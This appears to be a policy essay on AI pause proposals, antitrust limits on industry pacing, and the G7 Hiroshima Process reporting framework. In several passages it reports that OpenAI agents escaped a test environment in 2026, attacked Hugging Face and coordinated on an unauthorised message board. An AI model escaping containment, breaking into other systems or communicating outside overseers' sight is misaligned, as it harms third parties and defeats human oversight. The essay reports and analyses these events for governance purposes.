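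One reply is that a legislature can make developers disclose their training data and also limit their next training run. The letter also called for watermarks and liability rules, and the DAIR statement agreed with some of its recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, conceded that it combined worries about propaganda and job losses with the worry about losing control of AI, though the two need very different responses. He thought a pause would lay the groundwork for dealing with either.

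The DAIR statement called the risks from more capable systems "hypothetical", a word that has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The incident does support the statement's point about responsibility, because OpenAI built those agents and ran the test. Bender has not softened her position. *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats predictions of AI doom as another form of the hype that sells AI.

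### Lost benefits and distant dangers

Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected for nearly the opposite reason, because they think AI does a great deal of good. On 7 April 2023 they held an online talk called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. Ng said people were finding uses for existing models in education, health care and coaching, and that anything better than GPT-4 would improve all of these, according to the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

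LeCun was happy for governments to regulate AI products, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research. He compared a pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he said turned a centre of mathematics into an intellectual backwater.

LeCun and Ng both thought dangerous systems were far away. LeCun expected AI to match human intelligence within the next few decades, but said that trying to make such a system safe in 2023 would be like designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. Ng asked how a six-month pause would help with the other forty-nine and a half years if developing such a system took fifty.

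Their case is easier to judge as a comparison of costs. A pause is worth having if

Δp × L > C

where C is the benefit people lose by waiting, L is the loss if AI causes a catastrophe, and Δp is how much the pause lowers the probability of that catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting costs $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The pause then has to lower the probability by more than one in a thousand. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, held that the pause would slow valuable innovations and do little good, which amounts to a large C and a Δp close to zero.

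Mowshowitz thought C was small too. During a pause, companies could keep collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it. They could then train its successor six months later with almost six months' progress in methods. But if developers catch up that quickly, a short pause adds little safety directly, and a long one may create a compute overhang. Mowshowitz accepted that the direct effect would be slight, but he valued the pause mainly as practice, since companies that had paused together once would trust each other more easily when more was at stake.

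Ng also argued that building AI is how people make it safer, and pointed out that ChatGPT was much less toxic than GPT-3. But that improvement came largely from training an existing kind of model to follow instructions. The letter did not ask anyone to stop such work and asked for more of it.

Later events contradicted some of what LeCun and Ng said about AI's capabilities. LeCun said that language models "can't really plan". Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, because he assumed that escape would require an artificial general intelligence (a system roughly as capable as a person across the board) that could outwit billions of people. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. This required planning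 but not the ability to outwit humanity. The larger claims are still open. No AI has come close to overpowering people, and most of the few decades LeCun spoke of have yet to pass.

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that he has no worries about the recent incidents either. He said that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them and that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Better-designed environments might well have prevented this attack. But in 2023 he thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build superintelligent systems would fail to give them good objectives. The agents broke into another company, and if that was what OpenAI had asked of them, writing good objectives is harder than he suggested.

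The attack is also a problem for LeCun's distinction between products and research. When someone in the 2023 audience asked what would justify a pause, he said that if a small trial did real harm, the company should stop that product, without any ban on AI research. But roughly 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on an internal research model, not a product.

Ng made a similar argument in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. He argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

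### A badly drawn target

Other critics could accept a limit but objected to where the letter set it. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In April 2023, Sam Altman told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked most of the technical nuance about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If so, OpenAI, the letter's most obvious target, could have signed it and changed very little.

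Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, found the choice of GPT-4 as the limit suspicious. It was probably the most powerful model at the time, so the limit would stop OpenAI from advancing while other companies caught up, including those whose employees had signed the letter. He argued that someone who really wanted to reduce the risk would have asked for a stricter pause, with a much lower limit and a length of more than six months, because democracies cannot pass the necessary laws that quickly.

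Elon Musk's actions strengthened this suspicion. He had registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it as xAI in July, well within the six months he had asked others to observe. He did not break the letter's terms, since the new company had nothing close to GPT-4. As Spinellis had complained, the letter left newcomers free to train models up to OpenAI's level.

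In reply, Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 in those six months, and he doubted that a pause would have seriously reduced OpenAI's lead. A limit below GPT-4 would have stopped many projects that were only repeating what OpenAI had already done. Musk's motives are weak evidence about the other signatories and no evidence about whether the next model was dangerous.

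Defining the limit with a number would remove the vagueness, but any fixed limit would still let developers below it catch up. When the pause ends, more of them will be at the same level and ready to race. Altman has since run into the problem of vagueness himself, with the perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

### Who would hold the power

Ng objected that some teams would not stop unless governments made them. In Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, he said it would set a terrible precedent for governments to pause new technologies they don't understand. His worry is reasonable, because an authority that can forbid a training run has to know who owns the necessary chips and how they use them, and it may keep its powers after the danger has passed.

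By September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed pacing, critics were talking more about the power of the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption from competition law. He argued that the combination would protect them from new rivals, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, did not want a few commercially aligned companies to write the rules for such an important technology.

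The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving and suggested that warnings about dangerous AI are useful publicity for companies about to sell shares. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, was less dismissive. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported his advice to OpenAI and Anthropic that, because they are the frontier, they could avoid superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He did not want regulators to give them special treatment in return.

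Spinellis feared that a pause would help lagging companies, while Ferguson and Burry fear that it would protect the leaders. Either could happen, depending on the rules. A ceiling on capability restrains the leaders and lets others catch up. Large companies can more easily afford expensive licences and audits, so these requirements protect incumbents, especially if they also apply to small developers. A ceiling with light requirements for developers below it would answer much of Ferguson's objection, provided that the leading companies did not set the ceiling.

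There is more agreement on outside scrutiny. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves but supports independent evaluations. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supports them and insists that a handful of companies must not control AI, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported.

### Zuckerberg's alternative

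Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks each company should set its own pace. He wrote in September 2026 that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as it can train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As an example, he said Meta had held back its AI agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to wait. He also wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to race towards recursive self-improvement.

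Zuckerberg sees two incentives for AI labs to regulate themselves. Nobody will want to use an agent that ignores instructions, and a company whose system causes harm may have to pay for it. He also supports independent evaluators and wants more of them, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). He had argued in an essay the month before that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI. Later in September he again opposed an industry-wide slowdown but accepted that companies could pause over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

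The Muse delay shows that a company can wait by itself and survive, but it was a delay to a release, and customers can't reject a model they never see. Hugging Face had not chosen OpenAI's agents as a customer would. Liability also covers internal tests, but it applies only after the damage, and no company can pay more than it owns. Zuckerberg's incentives are therefore weaker for the rare disasters that worry Amodei than for ordinary product faults.

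### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agree to hold back a better model, customers go without it, however good the developers' reasons, much as customers pay more for less oil when producers agree to pump less.

Courts apply this ban in two ways, as Holland & Knight explain. They treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal in themselves. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a pacing agreement as simply a limit on output, in which case the safety argument would probably not make it legal.

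The argument might be hard to defend even under the gentler test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and claimed that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as the danger. Amodei's case for pacing seems similar, since it holds that competition pushes developers to move too fast.

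The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. They can fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, and any one of them can slow down alone. Sacks's advice that two leading developers should agree not to build superintelligence is the legally risky option.

American enforcers have mostly said that joint safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. An agreement on how fast to develop models, or when to release them, goes well beyond sharing such information.

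This helps explain why the companies gave different accounts of what they needed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, didn't think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* then reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

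Several routes could make cooperation safer, with quite different degrees of protection:

| Route | Who provides it | What it would do | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Justice Department and FTC | Explain which kinds of cooperation they are unlikely to challenge | Private and state lawsuits, though courts may give the statement some weight |
| Business-review letter | Justice Department | State its intentions about one proposed arrangement | The same lawsuits, and anything outside the proposal |
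| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Existing law | Give partial protection to joint research | An agreement whose purpose is to slow research |
| New exemption | Congress | Make a defined form of pacing lawful | Conduct outside the definition, and foreign competition law |
| Legal limit on development | Congress | Require each company to slow down, so that none needs an agreement with its rivals | Private deals that go beyond the law |

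Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and sharing incident reports, but it is less convincing for a coordinated slowdown, which already carries a real risk of a lawsuit. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new case over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. Whether such cooperation needs special protection was still an open question on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to contributors.

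Embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, avoid most of the difficulty because each company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals. For an actual slowdown, a legal limit is the simplest solution, but it gives a government the power that Ng objected to in 2023.

### Objections of fact and of value

Some of these objections depend on facts that people could in principle establish. A pause would achieve much less if rivals in China or elsewhere carried on regardless, if nobody could catch a developer that cheated, or if researchers learned nothing during it that they could not have learned while development continued. Another factual question is whether dangerous systems are decades away, as Ng and LeCun claim. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he came to favour slowing down because he thinks the models have changed.

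Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. DAIR wants lawmakers to attend first to people whom AI companies are harming now, and no forecast can settle how to weigh those people's claims against those of possible future victims. People who agreed on every estimate of what a pause would gain and lose could still disagree about whether to give up guaranteed benefits to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. LeCun defends free research partly on principle. Gomez also objects partly on principle to letting a few companies write the rules, and his objection would stand even if they wrote good ones. Competition law involves both kinds of question, since judges decide whether a pacing agreement is legal today, but Congress would have to decide whether safety justifies an exception.

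## The case for common rules through the G7

People who object to a few AI companies writing the rules need someone else to write them, and a single government has limited power over developers in other countries. Supporters of the G7 think its members are the right governments to start with. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government could enforce any standard it accepts. EU law applies to the same companies only because they want to do business in Europe.

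The G7 can also agree on a text in a few months because it includes only seven governments and the EU, whereas a treaty open to every country would have to satisfy nearly two hundred governments. When the G7's digital ministers (2023) completed their first framework for AI that December, they wrote that it showed "democracies can act quickly".

Companies have a more practical reason to like the idea. A developer that sells one model in Toronto, Tokyo and Paris would rather test and document it once than three times, for regulators who each want something slightly different. Salesforce, an American maker of business software, says the G7's work reduces this fragmentation in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a policy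 body of mostly wealthy democracies, and it does much of the G7's research on AI.)

Nobody seriously disputes where the developers are. The value of the speed and the shared standard depends on what the G7 has produced since 2023.

### The Hiroshima Process from May to December 2023

After the leaders set up the Hiroshima Process in May, the ministers spent the summer working out which risks concerned them most. The OECD wrote a report on generative AI using the members' input, and the ministers welcomed it on 7 September. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They called on developers to commit to the Code and told their ministers to finish a broader framework by the end of the year.

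The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. It has four parts:

- **The OECD's report** identifies the risks and opportunities of generative AI that the members regard as priorities.
- **The Guiding Principles** are eleven short statements of what responsible developers do. In December the ministers extended them to everyone who builds, sells or uses advanced AI, wherever they are relevant, and said that users of open-source systems were not exempt. They also added a twelfth principle, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.
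- **The Code of Conduct** gives developers more detailed guidance, in the form of eleven actions.
- **Project-based cooperation** covers joint work with the OECD, UNESCO and others, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

The Code took a little over five months to agree, which is very fast for an international text. It helped that the Code is voluntary, so governments could sign it whether they wanted a strict law or none at all. In December the ministers called the result the first successful international framework of its kind, although developers had had little time to follow it.

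### The eleven actions

The eleven actions in the Code correspond to the eleven Guiding Principles for developers. The quoted words in this table come from the principles, and the numbers give their order there.

| Purpose | What developers should do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | "Identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" before and after release (1); "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities" and misuse after release (2); "prioritize research" on risks (8) | Which measures are appropriate, and how much risk is too much |
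| Inform other people | "Publicly report" what a system can and cannot do (3); "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents (4); "develop, implement and disclose" policies for managing risk (5) | How much detail to give, and how soon after an incident |
| Protect systems and data | "Invest in and implement robust security controls" (6); "implement appropriate data input measures" and protect personal data and intellectual property (11) | How strong the protection must be, and against whom |
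| Identify AI-generated content | "Develop and deploy" watermarks or similar techniques (7) | Whether a technique is feasible yet |
| Serve wider goals | "Prioritize" AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education (9); "advance the development" of technical standards (10) | How much effort is enough |

The verbs in this list differ greatly in strength. Outsiders can check whether a company has "publicly reported" its model's limitations. But a company can hardly fail at "working towards" reporting incidents, since holding one meeting on the subject is enough to claim it. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the list set no deadline for telling the victim.

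None of the eleven actions contains a number or sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company could follow all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

The Code does have one advantage over proposals to regulate only products, because Action 1 applies throughout development and so also covers internal research models like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

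### How the reporting framework works

A voluntary code is of little use if nobody knows who follows it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's ministers committed to monitoring the Code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) explains that the members then asked the OECD to find a way to do this. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

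The reporting framework works like this:

1. An organisation that develops or uses advanced AI decides to take part. It has to be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI.
2. Its staff fill in the questionnaire online. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.
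3. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website, under the organisation's name.
4. The organisation may then appear under the "HAIP Brand", which signals that it has committed to the Code and filed a report.
5. The OECD analyses the reports together and invites each organisation to update its own every year.

The OECD states on the page listing the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication, and that each organisation alone is responsible for their accuracy. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) noted at the launch that a listing does not mean that the OECD endorses a company's practices or has confirmed that it complies with the Code.

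The questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* follow the Code closely. The section on identifying risks, for example, covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. It includes an open-ended question about how organisations test whether a system is fit to move beyond the development stage, and a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to help identify risks.

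### The first round of reports

Nineteen organisations had reported in the first round of the G7 scheme by late April 2025. They included Microsoft, several of Japan's largest technology companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reported, so supporters could fairly say that the scheme had reached the companies that matter most.

By the time the OECD finished its analysis in September, a twentieth organisation had joined them. The OECD (2025) found that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reported that the bigger companies were further ahead in assessing risks to society as a whole. Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and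 tended to give information directly to clients in their contracts.

Readers have to take the word "increasingly" partly on trust, because there was no earlier round of reports for comparison. The twenty organisations volunteered to describe their own practices, and those with poor practices had good reason not to take part. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. Many of the companies named EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so binding European law helped shape their answers to the voluntary G7 questionnaire.

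The most thorough outside study is by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the 24 reports that had appeared by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese, seven were American, two were Canadian and two were German. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom had reported.

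The reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on specific models, and ten did both. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Anthropic's 10, according to a table by Bogen and colleagues. A shorter report isn't necessarily worse, but about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change or delete later.

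Even the detailed answers were hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the companies under the most public scrutiny may disclose less detail than they could, because they prefer to refer readers to documents they have already polished.

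The questions are partly to blame for the vagueness. If the OECD asks whether a company has a privacy policy, a company that has one can simply answer yes. Some of the vagueness also suited the participants. When researchers from the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations and suggested ranking or scoring the reports, they met objections. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which describes those interviews, found that companies were writing for five different audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. A report written to impress a ministry probably won't answer the questions of an engineer choosing a supplier.

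Still, filling in the form had some value for companies because it made them work out who was responsible for what and exposed gaps between departments. A large company can find it difficult to say who has the authority to stop a release.

### Version 2.0

By the end of 2025, the total had reached 25 reports. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French trade-press article, called this a modest result for an initiative of the world's major economies. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 digital ministers' meeting.

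According to the OECD (2026), the new version has different questions for developers of models, developers of applications and organisations that only use AI. It also covers AI agents, which the 2023 texts do not mention by name. The OECD said it particularly wanted to attract smaller companies, which rarely have a compliance department that can write 60 pages.

Several questions now combine tick-boxes with a written explanation, which is the change most useful to outsiders. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and then see how each describes it.

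The OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all reported again. Nine of the 31 organisations were French, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which suggests that a government's encouragement matters a good deal. Italy and the United Kingdom still had no reporting organisations, and neither Meta nor Elon Musk's xAI filed a report in either year.

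The first figures concern agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use them. Of those 26:

- 20 describe specific practices for identifying the risks that come with agents.
- 16 explain how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime.
- 8 assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems to which it connects.

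The damage an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, yet fewer than a third of these organisations describe an assessment that takes this into account. Some of the other 18 may do such an assessment without mentioning it. But in 2025, even this rough count would have required reading every report and guessing what it meant.

### How many companies have "joined"?

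News reports and company announcements often say that an organisation has "joined" the framework, and the totals don't match because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Organisations that reported in the first round | April 2025 |
| 25 | Reports published in the first year | December 2025 |
| 57 countries and one region | Governments in the Friends Group | January 2026 |
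| 56 | Organisations that had promised a version 2.0 report | May 2026 |
| 52 | Members of the Partners Community | Later in 2026 |
| 31 | First batch of version 2.0 reports | October 2026 |

The figure of 56 almost certainly refers to pledges to complete a report rather than completed reports. At the launch, the OECD said that more than 50 organisations had made this pledge, and it published a list of about that many names. The Canadian software company OpenText (2026) announced on 29 May that it had "joined" the framework that day, but its report did not appear until October.

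Pledges have not reliably predicted which organisations would report. By late November, only about twenty of the organisations on the list had published a report under version 2.0. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI had not. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list. Organisations that have not yet reported still have time, since the OECD accepts reports throughout the year. It originally asked for them by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis, but has since moved that date to 15 January 2027.

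The Friends Group consists of governments that support the aims of the Hiroshima Process. Membership does not require a country to pass a law or any company to report. The Partners Community consists of international organisations and private companies that help those governments and encourage developers to take part. It had 27 members in January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues. The figure of 52 is from later that year. Some members have filed reports, but adding the 52 to the 56 would count several companies twice and still not show how many had reported.

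Supporters see the Friends Group as the best evidence that a small club can set a standard for many more countries. The group shows that the texts are acceptable far beyond the G7, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because accepting them requires nothing of those countries.

### What a reader learns from OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, filed in April 2025 under the original questionnaire, shows roughly how much an outsider can learn about a frontier developer's risk testing.

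OpenAI says it grades its models by how dangerous their capabilities could be. A model graded "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The tests cover a model's ability to help with chemical and biological attacks, to hack, and to act autonomously. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, several months with different versions of the model. Government institutes in the United States and Britain and two independent groups, METR and Apollo, also tested OpenAI's models.

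A business customer could use this report because it establishes that outsiders test the models before release and roughly what they look for. A rival that did much less would find it awkward to write its own report.

But in its answers on testing, OpenAI doesn't report how any model scored, what the outside testers found or what changed as a result. For some of this, it refers to its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. The GPT-4o example was also eleven months old by then. When asked about using incident reports, OpenAI answered "yes", which was all the form allowed.

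The OECD also asked when testing takes place in secure environments. OpenAI replied that it uses them for unreleased models, among other cases, with access limited to authorised people, activity logs and monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they mostly guard against people getting in or information leaking out. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. Nobody could have judged from this answer whether that was likely, because neither the question nor the reply dealt with a model that might try to escape.

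The OECD can only publish what it receives, but the European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU AI Act. It can demand the technical documentation of a general-purpose model, which for the most capable models includes evaluation results. It can also request access to the model to test it, and fine a company that refuses.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and covers incident response and model reporting. It is worth reading alongside the G7 report to learn how OpenAI manages its most serious risks, though it is OpenAI's own account.

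### One set of evidence for several laws

Supporters hope the G7 countries will make their rules interoperable, so that evidence a company prepares under one country's rules is also useful under another's. They don't generally expect the countries to pass identical laws.

A little arithmetic shows why a common standard helps. The G7 countries and the EU have about five separate legal systems for AI: those of Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and EU law for France, Germany and Italy. If officials want to work out how each system's requirements translate into every other's, the number of comparisons for n systems is

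n × (n − 1) / 2

which is 10 when n is 5. If each of them instead compares its requirements with one common standard, they need only 5. The saving grows quickly. If all 57 countries in the Friends Group had separate laws, they would need 1,596 comparisons in pairs but only 57 with a common standard.

In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, compared the version 2.0 questions with the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern something the EU regime also covers, and that 58% of those show strong or partial alignment. This means about 46% of all the questions align at least partly with European requirements. That is a respectable overlap for a questionnaire that also has to suit Japan and the United States, though the paper's description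 of it as "substantial" is a little generous.

The overlap mostly saves work in one direction. A company can reuse evidence it gathered for the EU in its G7 report, but filing a G7 report does not exempt it from the EU's requirements. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. For now, the G7 questionnaire is an additional form for developers that sell in Europe, though an easier one to fill in.

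The companies' argument would be much stronger if governments agreed to accept a common report as proof of compliance with part of their own law. Regulators are unlikely to do that while nobody checks the reports, so the saving that companies want depends on having the reports verified.

### Can law build on voluntary reports?

The framework is easy to criticise because participation is voluntary, companies report on themselves, and there is no penalty for giving a false answer or not answering. Bogen and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic, warn that observers may come to see the reports as a public-relations exercise. They add that public reporting alone probably won't ensure that companies manage risks well. When they looked, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had filled it in.

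Supporters reply that reporting is a beginning. The ministers wrote in December 2023 that the Guiding Principles could inform their policymaking as they developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. On this view, governments first need companies to describe the same practices in the same terms, so that lawmakers can see what is normal in the industry before writing it into law.

For example, a legislator who wanted to require specific practices for identifying the risks of agents would learn that 20 of 26 organisations already report having them, so the rule should be fairly easy to follow. Requiring an assessment of the whole system would mean a change for as many as 18 of the 26. It could still be a good rule, since the practices most companies lack may be the ones most worth requiring, but the legislator would know to allow more time and expect more resistance.

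This is a real advantage, and version 2.0 has increased it. But a legislator would be learning what 31 volunteers say they do, and the companies that most need a law may be among those that stayed away. Companies also have a reason to keep their answers bland, because one that admits a weakness invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Bogen and colleagues suggest asking for more numbers, giving examples of good answers, and having companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result. They also suggest that governments and large corporate customers consider the reports when they buy or fund AI. The G7 governments are big customers, so a developer that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to report and to report well. The governments wouldn't need a consensus, because any one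 of them could begin with its own purchases.

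## The case against relying on the G7

A G7 text has no legal force, and most of the world has no part in writing it. Some sceptics want binding laws with penalties instead. Others object to the G7's membership and would move the work to the United Nations, where nearly every country has a seat, or to a coalition led by the United States.

### Texts without legal force

A voluntary code is harder to keep when following it would mean losing a lead to a rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pause pledge even though it had written the pledge itself, and a government can abandon a G7 commitment just as easily after an election.

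Canada joined the Paris Call, another voluntary declaration, in November 2026. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, had nothing against its contents. But without regulators to follow it up, he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

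That is too broad as a claim about international agreements in general. The G7 has started at least three non-treaty arrangements that changed what governments or companies did, though some worked much better than others.

### Missile exports

In April 1987 the G7 governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, which was meant to stop more countries from getting missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Each member applies the same guidelines to the same list of equipment through its own export licensing.

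The strictest part of the list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and their main components. Members have a strong presumption against exporting these, and they never sell the factories that make them. They decide case by case on less sensitive items, such as fuels and electronics that also have civilian uses. The 500 kg threshold was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Because a rocket flies further with a lighter load, officials judge a missile by what it could do rather than by the range its seller advertises.

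When a member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before making the same sale, because a refusal achieves nothing if the buyer can go to another seller. In 1990 the US Congress added sanctions on foreign companies that traded in listed items, so ignoring the guidelines could be expensive even for companies outside the regime.

The Missile Technology Control Regime now has 35 members, including Russia and India. Argentina gave up the Condor II, a missile it was developing with Egypt and Iraq, after its European suppliers came under pressure and the United States pushed Argentina to stop. But North Korea copied Soviet missiles and sold its own to Iran and Pakistan, and China promised to follow the guidelines but never joined. The regime made missiles slower and more expensive to acquire, but it could not stop a country that had a supplier outside it.

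Members can also loosen the rules on their own. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as less sensitive, after failing to persuade the other members to change the list.

### Money laundering

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989. A year later it published forty recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. They are not legally binding, but the FATF has an unusually thorough way of finding out who follows them:

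1. Assessors from other countries study a country's laws, then visit and question its officials and banks.
2. They grade the laws and, separately, how well the laws work in practice.
3. The members discuss the report and publish it.
4. A country with serious gaps has time to fix them. If it fails, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of action, and the worst cases go on a "black list".

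Banks impose most of the penalty for being grey-listed. They check transactions with a listed country more closely, which costs money, and some stop doing business there. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Finance ministers are therefore willing to change many laws to avoid being listed.

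The FATF began with 16 members and now has 40, including China, which joined in 2007. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Its effect on crime is less clear. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. AI governance could fail in the same way, with developers passing every review while their models remain about as dangerous as before.

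### The global minimum tax

In June 2021 the G7 finance ministers agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they make a profit. By October, 136 countries and territories had joined. The rule works by letting governments collect whatever is missing:

top-up tax ≈ (15% − rate paid) × profit

Suppose a company makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. The top-up is €6 million. (The real calculation leaves out part of the profit, depending on the company's staff and equipment there.) The low-tax country can collect the €6 million. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven that stays out therefore gains very little, because the company just pays another government instead.

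This was a clever way to deal with holdouts, and it worked on small countries but not on the United States. The Biden administration had championed the deal, but Congress never passed it into law, and in January 2025 Donald Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the top-up tax to American companies.

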